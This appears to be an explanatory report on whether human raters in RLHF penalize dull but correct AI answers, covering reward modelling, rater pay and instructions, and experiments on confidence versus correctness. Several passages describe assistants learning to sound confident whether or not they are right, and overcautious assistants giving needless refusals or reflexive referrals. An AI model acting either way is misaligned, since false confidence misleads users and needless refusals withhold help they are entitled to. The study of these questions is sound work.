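# Do human raters penalize boring but correct answers from AI assistants?

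## What counts as a boring but correct answer, and how ratings train a model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn their style of answering partly from human ratings. A rater, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer collects many of these choices and trains the assistant to give more answers like the ones raters pick. If raters tend to pass over correct but boring answers, the assistant may learn to stop giving them.

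Suppose a person on the third day of a cold asks an assistant what to take. One answer is to rest, drink plenty of water and wait. Another confidently promises relief by the weekend from a five-step regimen: vitamin C with breakfast, echinacea at noon, raw garlic in the evening, then a salt-water gargle and steam before bed. Britain's health service supports the boring answer. According to the NHS's *Common cold* page, people should begin to feel better in about one to two weeks, and there is little evidence that vitamin C, echinacea or garlic speeds recovery, although the gargle and steam do soothe. Cold symptoms are usually at their worst after about three days and then fade, according to the BMJ's *Patient information* leaflet, so nearly anything a person starts on day three will seem to work. A user who tried the regimen could therefore vote honestly for the wrong answer.

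### From a choice to a trained assistant

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. They then have the model write several answers to each prompt, ask people to compare them, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. In the last stage, they adjust the language model to maximize its average score from the reward model, minus a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier version. The penalty is a measure of that drift multiplied by β, a number the developer chooses.

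The training record of the cold conversation contains only the prompt, the two answers and a mark for the winner. According to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF, raters often mark their preference on a graded scale, which developers then simplify. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but still reduced each mark to a win or loss before training the reward model. The record is therefore the same whether a rater found the regimen slightly better or far better. It also doesn't include whether either answer is true. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the other one.

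To turn wins and losses into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Inverting the formula gives the reward gap from A's win rate p, as r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If raters choose "rest and wait" over the regimen 43% of the time, the implied reward gap is ln(0.43 / 0.57), or about −0.28. A win rate of 25% would imply a gap of about −1.10.

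The reward model learns such a gap by minimizing its training loss, which for each pair is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). For 100 records of the cold pair, 43 won by the dull answer and 57 by the regimen, the total loss is smallest when the gap is −0.28. A modest preference among raters therefore becomes a consistently lower score for the dull answer. The number should be read cautiously, though. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". A 43% win rate could come from a hundred nearly indifferent raters or from two groups with strong, opposite preferences, and the formula gives −0.28 in both cases. The gap is also small, although later optimization can enlarge it.

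Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

### Five kinds of dull correct answer

A correct answer is "dull" here if it lacks something people like to receive: an action to take, a feeling of certainty, or new information. The examples for four of the five kinds of dull answer are about the common cold, and the example for the fifth is a question about sleep.

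| Kind | Question | Dull correct answer | Lively rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take no action | What should I take for a three-day cold? | Nothing special; rest, drink and wait | A five-step regimen |
| See a specialist | I have had a cold and a high temperature for four days. What is it? | See a doctor | A diagnosis and a home treatment |
| I don't know, or a hedged answer | Which day will I be well again? | Nobody can name the day; probably within two weeks | "By Saturday" |
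| It depends, or a clarifying question | Can I add this cold remedy to what I already take? | That depends; which medicines are you taking? | "Yes, go ahead" |
| The standard, well-known advice | How can I sleep better? | Keep a regular bedtime, skip late caffeine, darken the room | A little-known trick |

None of the dull replies about the cold is evasive. The NHS advises anyone who has had a high temperature for more than three days to see a GP. It also warns people taking paracetamol and ibuprofen tablets against adding other cough and cold medicines, because they may take too much. A good pharmacist would also ask the clarifying question.

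The table also separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that raters favour confidence, that they favour novelty, and that they favour actionability. Advice to wait can be confident and still give the reader nothing to do. Standard sleep advice is confident and gives the reader plenty to do, but it is familiar. "I don't know" is uncertain and usually gives the reader nothing to do. So an experiment on hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", can show that raters dislike uncertainty without showing whether familiar advice bores them.

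Real pairs usually differ in more than one way. Lambert's RLHF Book contrasts two replies to the sleep question. An early model's reply is a single sentence of standard advice. The richer reply gives much of the same advice under headings, with "quick wins" for tonight, a rule of thumb, and a closing suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. If a rater prefers the richer reply, nobody can tell from the choice alone whether the rater liked its layout, its length, its energy or its extra tip about morning light.

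Refusals of harmful requests don't count as boring but correct answers, because an assistant that declines to explain how to build a weapon is withholding the answer rather than giving a dull one such as "rest and wait." People who rate refusals are also partly rating the developer's safety policy. Developers draw a similar line in their own testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how safely the model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones, and treats needless refusals and excessive caveats as faults. Some of these faults resemble boring but correct answers. For example, a reflexive "please consult a doctor" in reply to a question about an ordinary three-day cold is incorrect because the person doesn't need a doctor. A workable test is whether a well-informed person, free to give any reply, would give this one.

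### The penalty and how to test for it

The penalty is how much less likely raters are to choose an answer because it is dull, with correctness held fixed. In its weak form, a dull correct answer loses to a lively answer that is equally correct, which would give users assistants with a tiresome manner. In its strong form, the dull correct answer loses to a lively wrong one, which would give users false answers. An example is raters preferring an answer that recommends echinacea and garlic to one that recommends rest.

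The strong form requires raters to prefer a lively wrong answer to a dull correct one, which takes more than a mild dislike of dullness. Suppose, as a simplification, that an answer's score is the sum of one amount for being correct and another for being lively, and that the difference between two scores gives the log-odds of winning. If dull answers win 43% of the time against equally correct lively ones, liveliness is worth 0.28. If the same raters pick the correct answer 70% of the time when both answers are equally lively, correctness is worth ln(0.70 / 0.30), or about 0.85. A dull correct answer then outscores a lively wrong one by 0.85 − 0.28 = 0.57 and wins about 64% of the time, so dullness lowers its win rate by six percentage points. The lively wrong answer wins more often only if liveliness is worth more than correctness. With these numbers, that requires raters who pick the correct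 answer less than 57% of the time when both answers are equally lively. Hardly anyone would do that badly on a question about the capital of France, but many people might on a question about a drug interaction, particularly if they aren't paid for the time it takes to check.

A clean test needs answers whose correctness was established beforehand by expert judgement or a trusted reference, not inferred from the raters' votes. It also needs versions of each answer that give the same advice but differ in dullness. For the cold, one version could be "Rest, drink plenty and give it a week or two", and the other "Start your recovery plan today: rest first, then fluids, then a week or two of patience". The versions also need to be the same length, because a difference in length could hide a penalty for dullness or create the appearance of one. Lambert lists wordiness and formatting among the known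 biases in preference data, and dull answers vary in length, since hedging adds words while advice to wait often takes only a line. Developers already treat length as a separate problem. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adjusts rewards for length and adds a bonus for concise answers of good quality.

Lambert describes a "prefix bias", in which how an answer opens has an outsized effect on whether raters choose it. People tend to put hedges at the front, so a test that compares "I'm not sure, but it is probably viral" with "It is viral" could be measuring a dislike of openings that delay the answer.

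A made-up example in Lambert's *Lecture 8* shows how quickly these things become hard to separate. One answer is "Paris", and the other adds how long Paris has been the capital, with a date, and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The rater in the example prefers the fuller answer. Both name the right city, so this looks like the weak form, but the fuller answer is also longer and more informative, and it includes a date that a careful rater ought to check.

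More information can be a good reason to prefer an answer. If every step in the cold regimen came from the NHS's own list (rest, fluids, a salt-water gargle, hot lemon and honey, steam from a shower), it would be as correct as "rest and wait" and more useful to someone with a sore throat. A rater who picked it would not be making a mistake. Raters can also have good reasons to mark down the other kinds of boring answer. "I don't know" should lose to a correct answer from another model. A clarifying question takes up a turn, which is wasted if every likely reply leads to the same advice, and a referral can mean a day off work. We should therefore expect low win rates for dull answers in ordinary data even from ideal raters, and these rates are evidence of a penalty only after we account for usefulness.

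### What human ratings are for in 2026

Human choices are now one source of reward among several. In mathematics and programming, a developer can replace the rater with a program that checks a proof or runs a set of tests. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) contrasts this with "subjective human preference annotation". Training on rewards from such checks, or from graders following a written rubric, has become a standard stage, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). Where no program can check the answer, another language model often compares the answers. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a human preference costs between one and ten dollars or more per prompt and an AI judgement less than a cent, and he reports that AI feedback eventually became the default.

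People are still part of the process. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes engaging workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material, and Google (2026) listed it again in a July summary of Gemini's training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on users' interactions with ChatGPT and on data that vendors create, but does not explicitly mention ratings. The companies have not disclosed how much weight human choices carry relative to AI ones in their newest models.

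NVIDIA publishes more details of its training. The reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) learned from HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons, and from votes on Arena, a public site where users compare answers from anonymous models. For the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), developers used a reward model to pick the best of several candidate chat answers, then trained the assistant to imitate the ones it picked. A reward model that gives dull answers lower scores could therefore shape an assistant before reinforcement learning begins.

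None of these methods suits dull correct answers well. Lambert describes preferences as the tool for questions without a right answer, such as which of two poems is better. "Rest and wait" is a right answer, but no program can test it, and it earns credit under a rubric only if the rubric's author thought to include it. That leaves human raters and AI judges, and the AI judges may have biases of their own. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates on the subject that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and AI labels are the reverse. That rule can't settle whether human raters are biased against dull answers, because it presumes they have little bias. Hiring more raters averages out their noise, but it would not remove a distaste for dull answers if most of them shared it.

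## Why raters might mark such answers down: checking costs, pay and instructions

A rater can see at a glance whether an answer sounds confident, looks thorough or gives the reader something to do. Checking whether it is true takes longer and may require knowledge the rater lacks. That difference in effort could by itself lead sensible, honest raters to mark down dull but correct answers. Pay, hiring and instructions can make the problem worse or correct it.

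### When checking pays

Take a pair in which one answer is right and the other wrong. A rater who goes by style alone picks the right one with probability q, and a rater who stops to check picks it with a higher probability, a. Let v stand for what a right choice is worth to the rater, in money or self-respect, and c for the cost of the time that checking takes. Checking is worthwhile when

(a − q) × v > c

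Researchers who study data labelling use models of this type. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), a rater weighs the payment against the effort, and the employer can influence that effort only through the terms of payment. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), the employer pays a bonus for right answers to hidden test items. The model makes the mild assumption that raters are more likely to catch an AI's mistake when they put in more effort.

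Suppose, with illustrative numbers throughout, that a user asks whether to add a cold remedy to the tablets they already take. One answer is "That depends; which tablets?" and the other is "Yes, go ahead". Looking up the ingredients and the official advice takes the rater four minutes, and they could earn 25 cents a minute on other comparisons, so c is $1. One comparison in 20 is a hidden test that pays a $2 bonus for the right choice. The rater can't tell which comparisons are tests, so a right choice is worth 10 cents on average. Checking makes the rater right 95% of the time, against 50% for a guess, so it raises the expected bonus by 4.5 cents, much less than the $1 it costs.

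The employer would have to raise the bonus to about $44 to make this check pay. A conscientious rater might check anyway, but only if they valued being right at more than about $2.20 per comparison. Checking the capital of France takes two seconds and costs less than a cent, so the $2 bonus is ample. The same rater will therefore verify the capital but guess about the tablets, even though a mistake about the tablets could hurt someone.

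Raters paid by the hour lose no money by taking time to check an answer, unless their employer also sets a pace. Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports something similar. The researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, a freelancing site where they could easily pay by the hour, than on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where they paid by the task. But MTurk workers were faster and supplied about 80% of the data.

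### What confidence tells a rater who doesn't check

A rater who skips the check still has the style of the answers to go on, and style can carry real information. Suppose, again for illustration, that right answers sound confident 80% of the time and wrong ones 40%. When one answer in a pair is confident and the other hedged, the odds that the confident one is right are

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.4) = 6 to 1

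or about 86%. Picking the confident answer is a reasonable thing to do here. It also makes checking look even less attractive, since a check now adds only nine percentage points of accuracy, and the bonus that would justify it climbs to about $215.

The inference fails when the honest answer is uncertain. Nobody can name the day a cold will end, so nearly every right answer to that question contains a hedge. If right answers sound confident 10% of the time and wrong ones 70%, the odds that a confident answer is right fall to 1 to 21, or less than 5%.

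Suppose nine in ten of the pairs a rater sees are ordinary and one in ten is like the question about the cold. A rater who always chooses the confident answer is right about 78% of the time, which an employer would consider decent work. Yet every mistake rejects a correct hedged answer, and about two-fifths of the mistakes come from the one pair in ten where nobody could honestly have been confident. A rule of thumb that usually works therefore produces the strong form of the penalty.

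The rule may also become less reliable as raters use it. An assistant that learns from these votes will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. As the 80% and 40% figures converge, confidence becomes a weaker sign of correctness, and a rater who still relies on it ends up guessing.

Of the three suspected preferences, the effort of checking answers best explains the one for confidence. It explains the preference for actionable answers less well, although a list of specific steps may look like the work of someone who knows the subject. It doesn't explain a preference for novelty, because it should lead raters to favor familiar advice. Most people already know that a regular bedtime helps with sleep, so they can confirm this from memory with almost no effort, but they would have to look up a little-known trick. If raters still prefer the trick, the reason must be something else,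 such as boredom or a reasonable wish to learn something new.

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) provides some evidence that checking an answer's substance takes longer than checking its presentation. It timed raters who judged presentation first and then substance, and substance generally took longer. Low scores also took longer than high ones, partly because raters who gave a score below 3 had to name specific faults, but the pattern also held among scores of 3 to 5. A rater in a hurry therefore has a reason to score answers that look good generously. Accuracy was among the quicker parts of the substance to judge, which could mean that the facts were easy or that raters didn't look them up. The study used whatever answers the systems produced, so it did not hold correctness fixed.

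There is also evidence that raters judge answers by surface features instead of checking them. Over three rounds of scoring in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Anthropic's researchers reported that their raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, which the researchers called probably among the simplest possible lies to debunk. Testing a link takes seconds, so under the model above many raters should have caught the broken ones. Their failure to do so suggests that they put very little value on checking or didn't think to do it. Neither study held correctness fixed, and a link may attract votes because it gives readers somewhere to go, whether or not it makes them more confident in the answer. Experiments also suggest that raters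 overlook more errors when an answer sounds assertive.

### Why "do nothing" is hard to credit

Advice to wait would also be at a disadvantage even if checking took no effort. The rater can see the relief by the weekend, the soothed throat and the plan that the five-step cold regimen offers. But waiting helps by avoiding harm, such as a double dose of paracetamol from two products that both contain it, and the rater has to imagine that harm to give the answer credit.

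A paid rater votes within minutes, usually on somebody else's problem, and never learns how it turned out. Even voting after the outcome is known might not help much. Suppose a remedy does nothing for colds and gives one user in 200 a bad reaction. Of 200 people who take it, 199 recover without trouble and may well credit the remedy, while 200 people who wait all recover too but have no remedy to credit. Seeing that waiting is better requires comparing the two groups, and a single rater sees only one case.

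Advice to see a doctor has a similar problem, because the visit is certain to take a morning but helps only if the doctor finds something.

This is only an argument, and testing it would require ratings of the same advice from before and after the outcome. It probably applies least to the common cold, since most adults have heard that rest is the treatment and will recognise good advice. It should apply more to an unfamiliar medical complaint, or to a worried investor whose best move is to leave the portfolio alone.

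### What developers tell raters to reward

Raters' votes reflect developers' instructions as well as their own tastes. The best-known published instructions are in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the making of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. While collecting training data, OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For its final evaluations, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. OpenAI trained the reward model on the earlier votes. Under those earlier instructions, a rater could have followed the rules and still rewarded a lively answer with a mistake in it. Such a vote would have reflected OpenAI's priorities at the time more than any taste for liveliness.

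Under the more careful evaluation rules, raters were to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer in most cases. They could prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless answer if it was much more helpful and the question was outside "high stakes" fields such as medical or legal advice. Raters should prefer "rest and wait" to the echinacea regimen, because the question is medical. They might be allowed to prefer a slightly exaggerated tip for tidying a wardrobe to a dull, accurate one.

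OpenAI also warned raters against vague answers to questions with a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, "It's not totally clear" is a bad answer because she didn't go to jail. Such an answer misleads the reader, so raters are right to mark it down.

Anthropic gave its raters more freedom, asking them to choose the more helpful and honest answer and largely letting them decide what helpfulness meant. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. A longer set of instructions, with more detailed examples, was stricter, asking raters to check specific claims and warning them that the model often made up facts, websites and statistics.

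The examples in those longer instructions are the best evidence that guidance can favour dull answers. In one, about introducing a new dog to a cat, Anthropic marked down a reply as incorrect and overconfident because it cited an invented statistic and promised a technique that "always has great results". It praised the reply that gave the standard advice to go slowly, give each animal a safe space and ask a vet or trainer for help if serious problems arose. In another, about flight prices, it called an exact dollar figure a "terrible response". The great response admitted that the assistant had no live prices, gave a rough estimate and suggested using a search engine.

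Anthropic still found fault with some dull replies. It judged a bare "I can't do internet searches, so I can't help" good but less helpful than the version with the estimate, and it marked down a request to hear more about the pets because the assistant didn't need the information. These judgements match the test of what a well-informed person would say. For important or sensitive questions, Anthropic wanted still more humility and encouragement to seek expert advice, so a rater who followed the instructions closely might even favour a referral that the user didn't need.

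Later projects gave raters varying instructions. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which built a simulator of human feedback, told raters to decide by their own judgement and preference. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) defined a helpful answer as one that addresses the question directly and correctly. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, required raters to say whether each response leaked sensitive details and whether it left out relevant ones before they chose a favourite. Separate questions like these make raters consider the harm of doing too much as well as too little.

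Instructions affect how raters score answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of raters checked answers for a list of errors and scored their overall quality, while another group gave only the overall score. The first group's overall scores tracked each type of error more closely. The comparison covered errors in general, not dull answers in particular, but it is direct evidence that a developer can change what raters reward by changing what they look for.

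Raters' written reasons are a limited guide to what they care about. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) limited these reasons to one or two sentences. Words related to helpfulness appear in 16.5% of them, compared with 39.2% in an earlier collection whose reasons were more than twice as long. Raters had less room to mention helpfulness, so the lower figure doesn't show that they cared less about it.

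### Pay, pace and work outside one's expertise

Under the working conditions reported for commercial raters, the model predicts little checking. Workers reviewing answers from Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, earned as little as $14 an hour and worked at "breakneck speeds", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which relays Bloomberg's interviews with staff at the contractors Appen and Accenture. Academic studies can pay even less. The 2025 study on preference alignment paid one cent per comparison, so a rater would have to make 1,400 comparisons an hour, or one every 2.6 seconds, to earn $14 an hour, which is too little time to read two answers, let alone check them.

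Expertise matters at least as much as time. In December 2024 Google told GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, that its workers rating Gemini's answers should no longer skip prompts outside their expertise, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report based on internal guidance. Earlier guidelines had told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The change left raters with some answers that were very hard for them to check. A rater who knows no pharmacology can still see which of two answers is better organised and more confidently worded.

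Many of these workers also have poor job security. According to AFP, most data labellers work freelance or on short contracts without employee protections. AFP also reports that almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic after several had complained about pay discrepancies and working conditions. Former GlobalLogic workers told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that they did not feel they were treated as respected professionals. An anonymous evaluator at the company wrote, in testimony that the American union CWA published, "I am treated like a robot". A union has an interest in collecting such testimony, and the people who talk to reporters may be unhappier than their colleagues.

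Raters were more positive in OpenAI's own survey. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and 18 found the task enjoyable. But the survey was small and voluntary, and OpenAI had commissioned the work, which may make the results look too favourable. Anthropic's researchers reported raising pay after raters pointed out that some models were slower to use.

These accounts make it plausible that many raters don't check answers. But none of them includes the raters' votes, so they can't show that worse-paid raters penalise dull answers more. The opposite could be true, since a rater who fears dismissal for approving a dangerous answer might choose "see a doctor" every time.

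### Selection by agreement

Employers can't verify every vote, so they often judge raters by how well they agree with someone else. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers, both on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text. For *AlpacaFarm*, five student authors labelled a set of pairs, built a test from 25 on which most of them agreed, and hired the 16 raters who matched them best. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this an "extension" model, in which raters stand in for the designers' judgement, and quotes OpenAI's statement that "we are aligning to our preferences".

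Raters who choose dull correct answers may pass or fail a screening test depending on who writes its reference labels. Imagine a test of 100 comparisons in which the labels favour a lively wrong answer 30 times. A rater who gets every comparison right agrees with the labels 70% of the time and falls below a 75% cutoff. A rater who makes the same 30 mistakes out of a taste for liveliness scores 100% and gets the job. If careful experts write the labels, the same cutoff favours raters who choose dull correct answers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) mentions one project that relied on a "super group" of raters who agreed closely with experts.

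*AlpacaFarm* also reports removing a rater whose choices matched those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, only about half the time. Choosing randomly between two options would produce the same rate, so this rater was probably careless. But a rater who resisted one of GPT-4's biases would also have looked like an outlier, so this method risks removing raters for the wrong reason.

Anthropic tried having raters review one another's conversations but found that agreement was a poor guide to quality. As conversations became more sophisticated, choosing between answers became harder, so people who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. The researchers instead hired raters based on their writing, and later found that raters agreed with them about 63% of the time. This avoided penalizing people for taking on hard questions, but it made the data noisier.

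A related problem is that majority voting, though good at removing random error, exaggerates any leaning most raters share. The one-cent study hired only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on past tasks, then took the majority of three votes. If each rater independently picks a dull correct answer 43% of the time, that answer wins a majority of three only about 40% of the time, and the implied reward gap grows from −0.28 to −0.42. With more voters per pair, the gap would grow further.

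Developers also discard votes from raters who can't decide. OpenAI encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality but dropped them before training its reward model. Anthropic kept only comparisons in which the rater expressed more than the weakest available preference. *PrivacyAlign* reviews each vote marked "unsure" and drops it after confirmation. These are ordinary ways of cleaning data, but they may discard the tie or faint preference of a careful rater who can't tell which answer about the tablets is right, while keeping the clear preference of a rater who simply trusts the confident answer.

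Other checks guard against careless voting. *PrivacyAlign* tracks how long each rater takes and removes clearly rushed work. It also requires a written explanation of a minimum length, and shows the rater an AI-written comparison of the two responses only after the rater has committed to a first judgement. These steps would make it harder for a hurried rater to judge on style alone. Overall, quality control could help or hurt dull answers, and its effect probably differs between projects.

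### Votes without a preference behind them

In the model so far, raters would prefer the correct answer if they knew which it was. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), drawing on decades of survey research, argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not express a preference, because people asked for an opinion will often produce one on the spot.

Researchers looked for people who had rated the same or very similar content more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI answers, 20% of the similar pairs received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to identical exchanges in which a user typed "Hello" and the assistant offered to help. The researchers themselves classified 25 of 44 PRISM cases with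 identical content and clearly different scores as showing no real preference. Because all 44 cases were inconsistent, that share does not apply to ratings in general.

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result comes from PluriHarms, where removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not simply cancel out. Some of that difference may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The raters also scored how harmful prompts were rather than choosing between answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

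If raters without a preference vote at random, their votes hide part of the penalty for dull answers. Suppose 30% of votes are coin flips and the remaining raters choose the dull correct answer 40% of the time. The recorded win rate is then 43%, which makes the real preference look milder than it is. If raters without a preference instead choose whichever answer stands out, for example by being confident or long, their votes add to the penalty. The PluriHarms results don't show which happens with dull answers.

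Ghafouri and colleagues raise another problem that bears more directly on actionability. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. The third will mark down "rest and wait" every time, so a check for consistency would never catch the problem, though clearer instructions might prevent it.

### Tired and distressed raters

Working conditions may also affect raters' judgement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people who rate for long periods under stress, or who see a lot of distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper includes five predictions and an audit plan, but no data from raters. Much of the evidence it cites for psychological strain comes from content moderation, a related job.

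By their arithmetic, such an effect would not average out. If a fraction f of votes comes from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. With 20% of votes affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward gap moves by about 0.12. Collecting more votes under the same conditions does not remove that shift, and may add less information than the number of votes suggests. In one of their examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

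Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favour warmth, which is different from favouring confidence, novelty or actionability. This is relevant to dull answers mainly when the answer is a referral, because they expect these raters to prefer answers that comfort the user at length before redirecting them. A distressed user who needs a doctor or a crisis line might then get sympathy first and the referral late. Tired raters might also check less towards the end of a shift, but that would be a second hypothesis that extends the first. Only developers and their contractors hold the records needed to check the prediction that most directly tests the role of raters' exposure.

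A developer could test fairly directly whether working conditions affect votes by giving randomly chosen raters more time, better pay or permission to skip unfamiliar topics, then counting how often each group chose a dull correct answer over a lively wrong one. None of the studies described here did this. Researchers have measured the extra time it takes to judge substance, the effect of instructions on scores and the instability of ratings, but none of those measurements isolated dull answers. The claims that low pay, agreement checks or strain turn raters against dull correct answers are still conjecture.

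## Experiments in which people rate answers

In experiments, researchers choose how two answers differ, so they can separate the effects of qualities that are mixed together in everyday ratings. One large experiment varied confidence while holding correctness fixed. The evidence on novelty is indirect, and none of the experiments here varied actionability on its own.

### Errors in confident text

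*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports two experiments from 2023. In one, crowdworkers judged 900 texts that summarised a news article, described a product or explained how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. The other group only scored each text from 1 to 5 for how happy they would be to receive it. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score.

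Refusals lowered the scores most, and factual errors lowered them far less. A refusal was almost never the right answer on these tasks, since a model given an article has no good reason to decline to summarise it. The result for refusals therefore doesn't show a penalty for dull correct answers. The people giving the scores may not have cared about the factual errors, or they may not have noticed them, since only the other group was told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia.

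Workers in that group earned 60 pence for each pair of texts, and their median pay was above £13 an hour, so even they typically spent less than three minutes checking both texts for every kind of error on the list.

The workers also had trouble judging accuracy separately from other qualities. As a test, the researchers showed them some texts written for a different prompt. Workers rated these texts as less factual as well as less relevant, even though the instructions explained that an irrelevant statement can still be true. If a poor first impression makes a text look less accurate, a dull answer could lose marks for accuracy because it disappoints the reader.

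For the other experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to change the style of the texts. One told the models to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another told them to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more varied how complex the language was. Crowdworkers supplied 7,200 annotations of 1,500 texts. Separate groups again scored quality and marked errors, and a third group rated how assertive and complex each text was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked a sample of the texts themselves. These are the shares of texts with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

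| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious texts, where the researchers found the fewest. In the assertive texts, they reported about one error for every eleven the researchers found. Among experiments from before 2025, this one gives the clearest reason to expect that raters will not notice when a confident answer is wrong.

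Some of these figures rest on few texts. The researchers checked 300 texts for each kind of error across five styles, or about 60 per style before they removed the refusals. The difference between 12.5% and 20.3% is therefore about half a dozen texts, and could be partly luck. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive texts is much too wide to be luck, although the researchers did not consider their own marks strictly unbiased.

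The experiment did not hold correctness fixed. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong, and the instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The instruction could also make the remaining answers less useful. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it wrote that it knew little about sloe gin, explained how to make ordinary gin and suggested asking a friend, so a sensible rater would prefer the recipe.

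The scores for overall quality are weak evidence of a penalty. The cautious texts received the lowest scores, and across all the texts, assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Raters may have rewarded an assertive tone, or they may have seen good answers as more assertive, and the researchers could not tell which. Length could also have contributed, since raters preferred longer texts up to the point where the texts became repetitive.

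### The same answer with a different confidence label

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, avoids most of these problems. The researchers showed 5,151 American adults who use generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. They randomly chose whether each person saw a correct or an incorrect answer. Most people also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, which could be a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a change to the wording. In the wording version, the low-confidence plant answer ended with a note that few sources listed the same instructions and that the user should double-check.

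The researchers varied confidence and correctness independently, so they could measure the effect of confidence with correctness held fixed. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62, a small but reliable difference. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person who saw a high-confidence answer would give a higher rating than a random person who saw a low-confidence one about 55% of the time. If we treat that as a win rate, the low-confidence answer would win 45% of the time, for a reward gap of about −0.2. This conversion is rough because each person rated the accuracy of one answer instead of choosing between two. Warren and colleagues suggest that direct comparisons might have produced stronger preferences.

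Correctness had hardly any more effect than the label. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, even though the incorrect plant answer recommended watering a snake plant every day and the incorrect medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. The researchers found no sign that the effect of confidence depended on whether the answer was correct. If the two effects are added, a correct answer with low confidence and an incorrect one with high confidence would both receive about 3.7.

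This is close to the strong form of the penalty. These readers had only a weak preference for confidence, but they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so a label that raised ratings by a seventh of a point was enough to cancel out the advantage of being correct.

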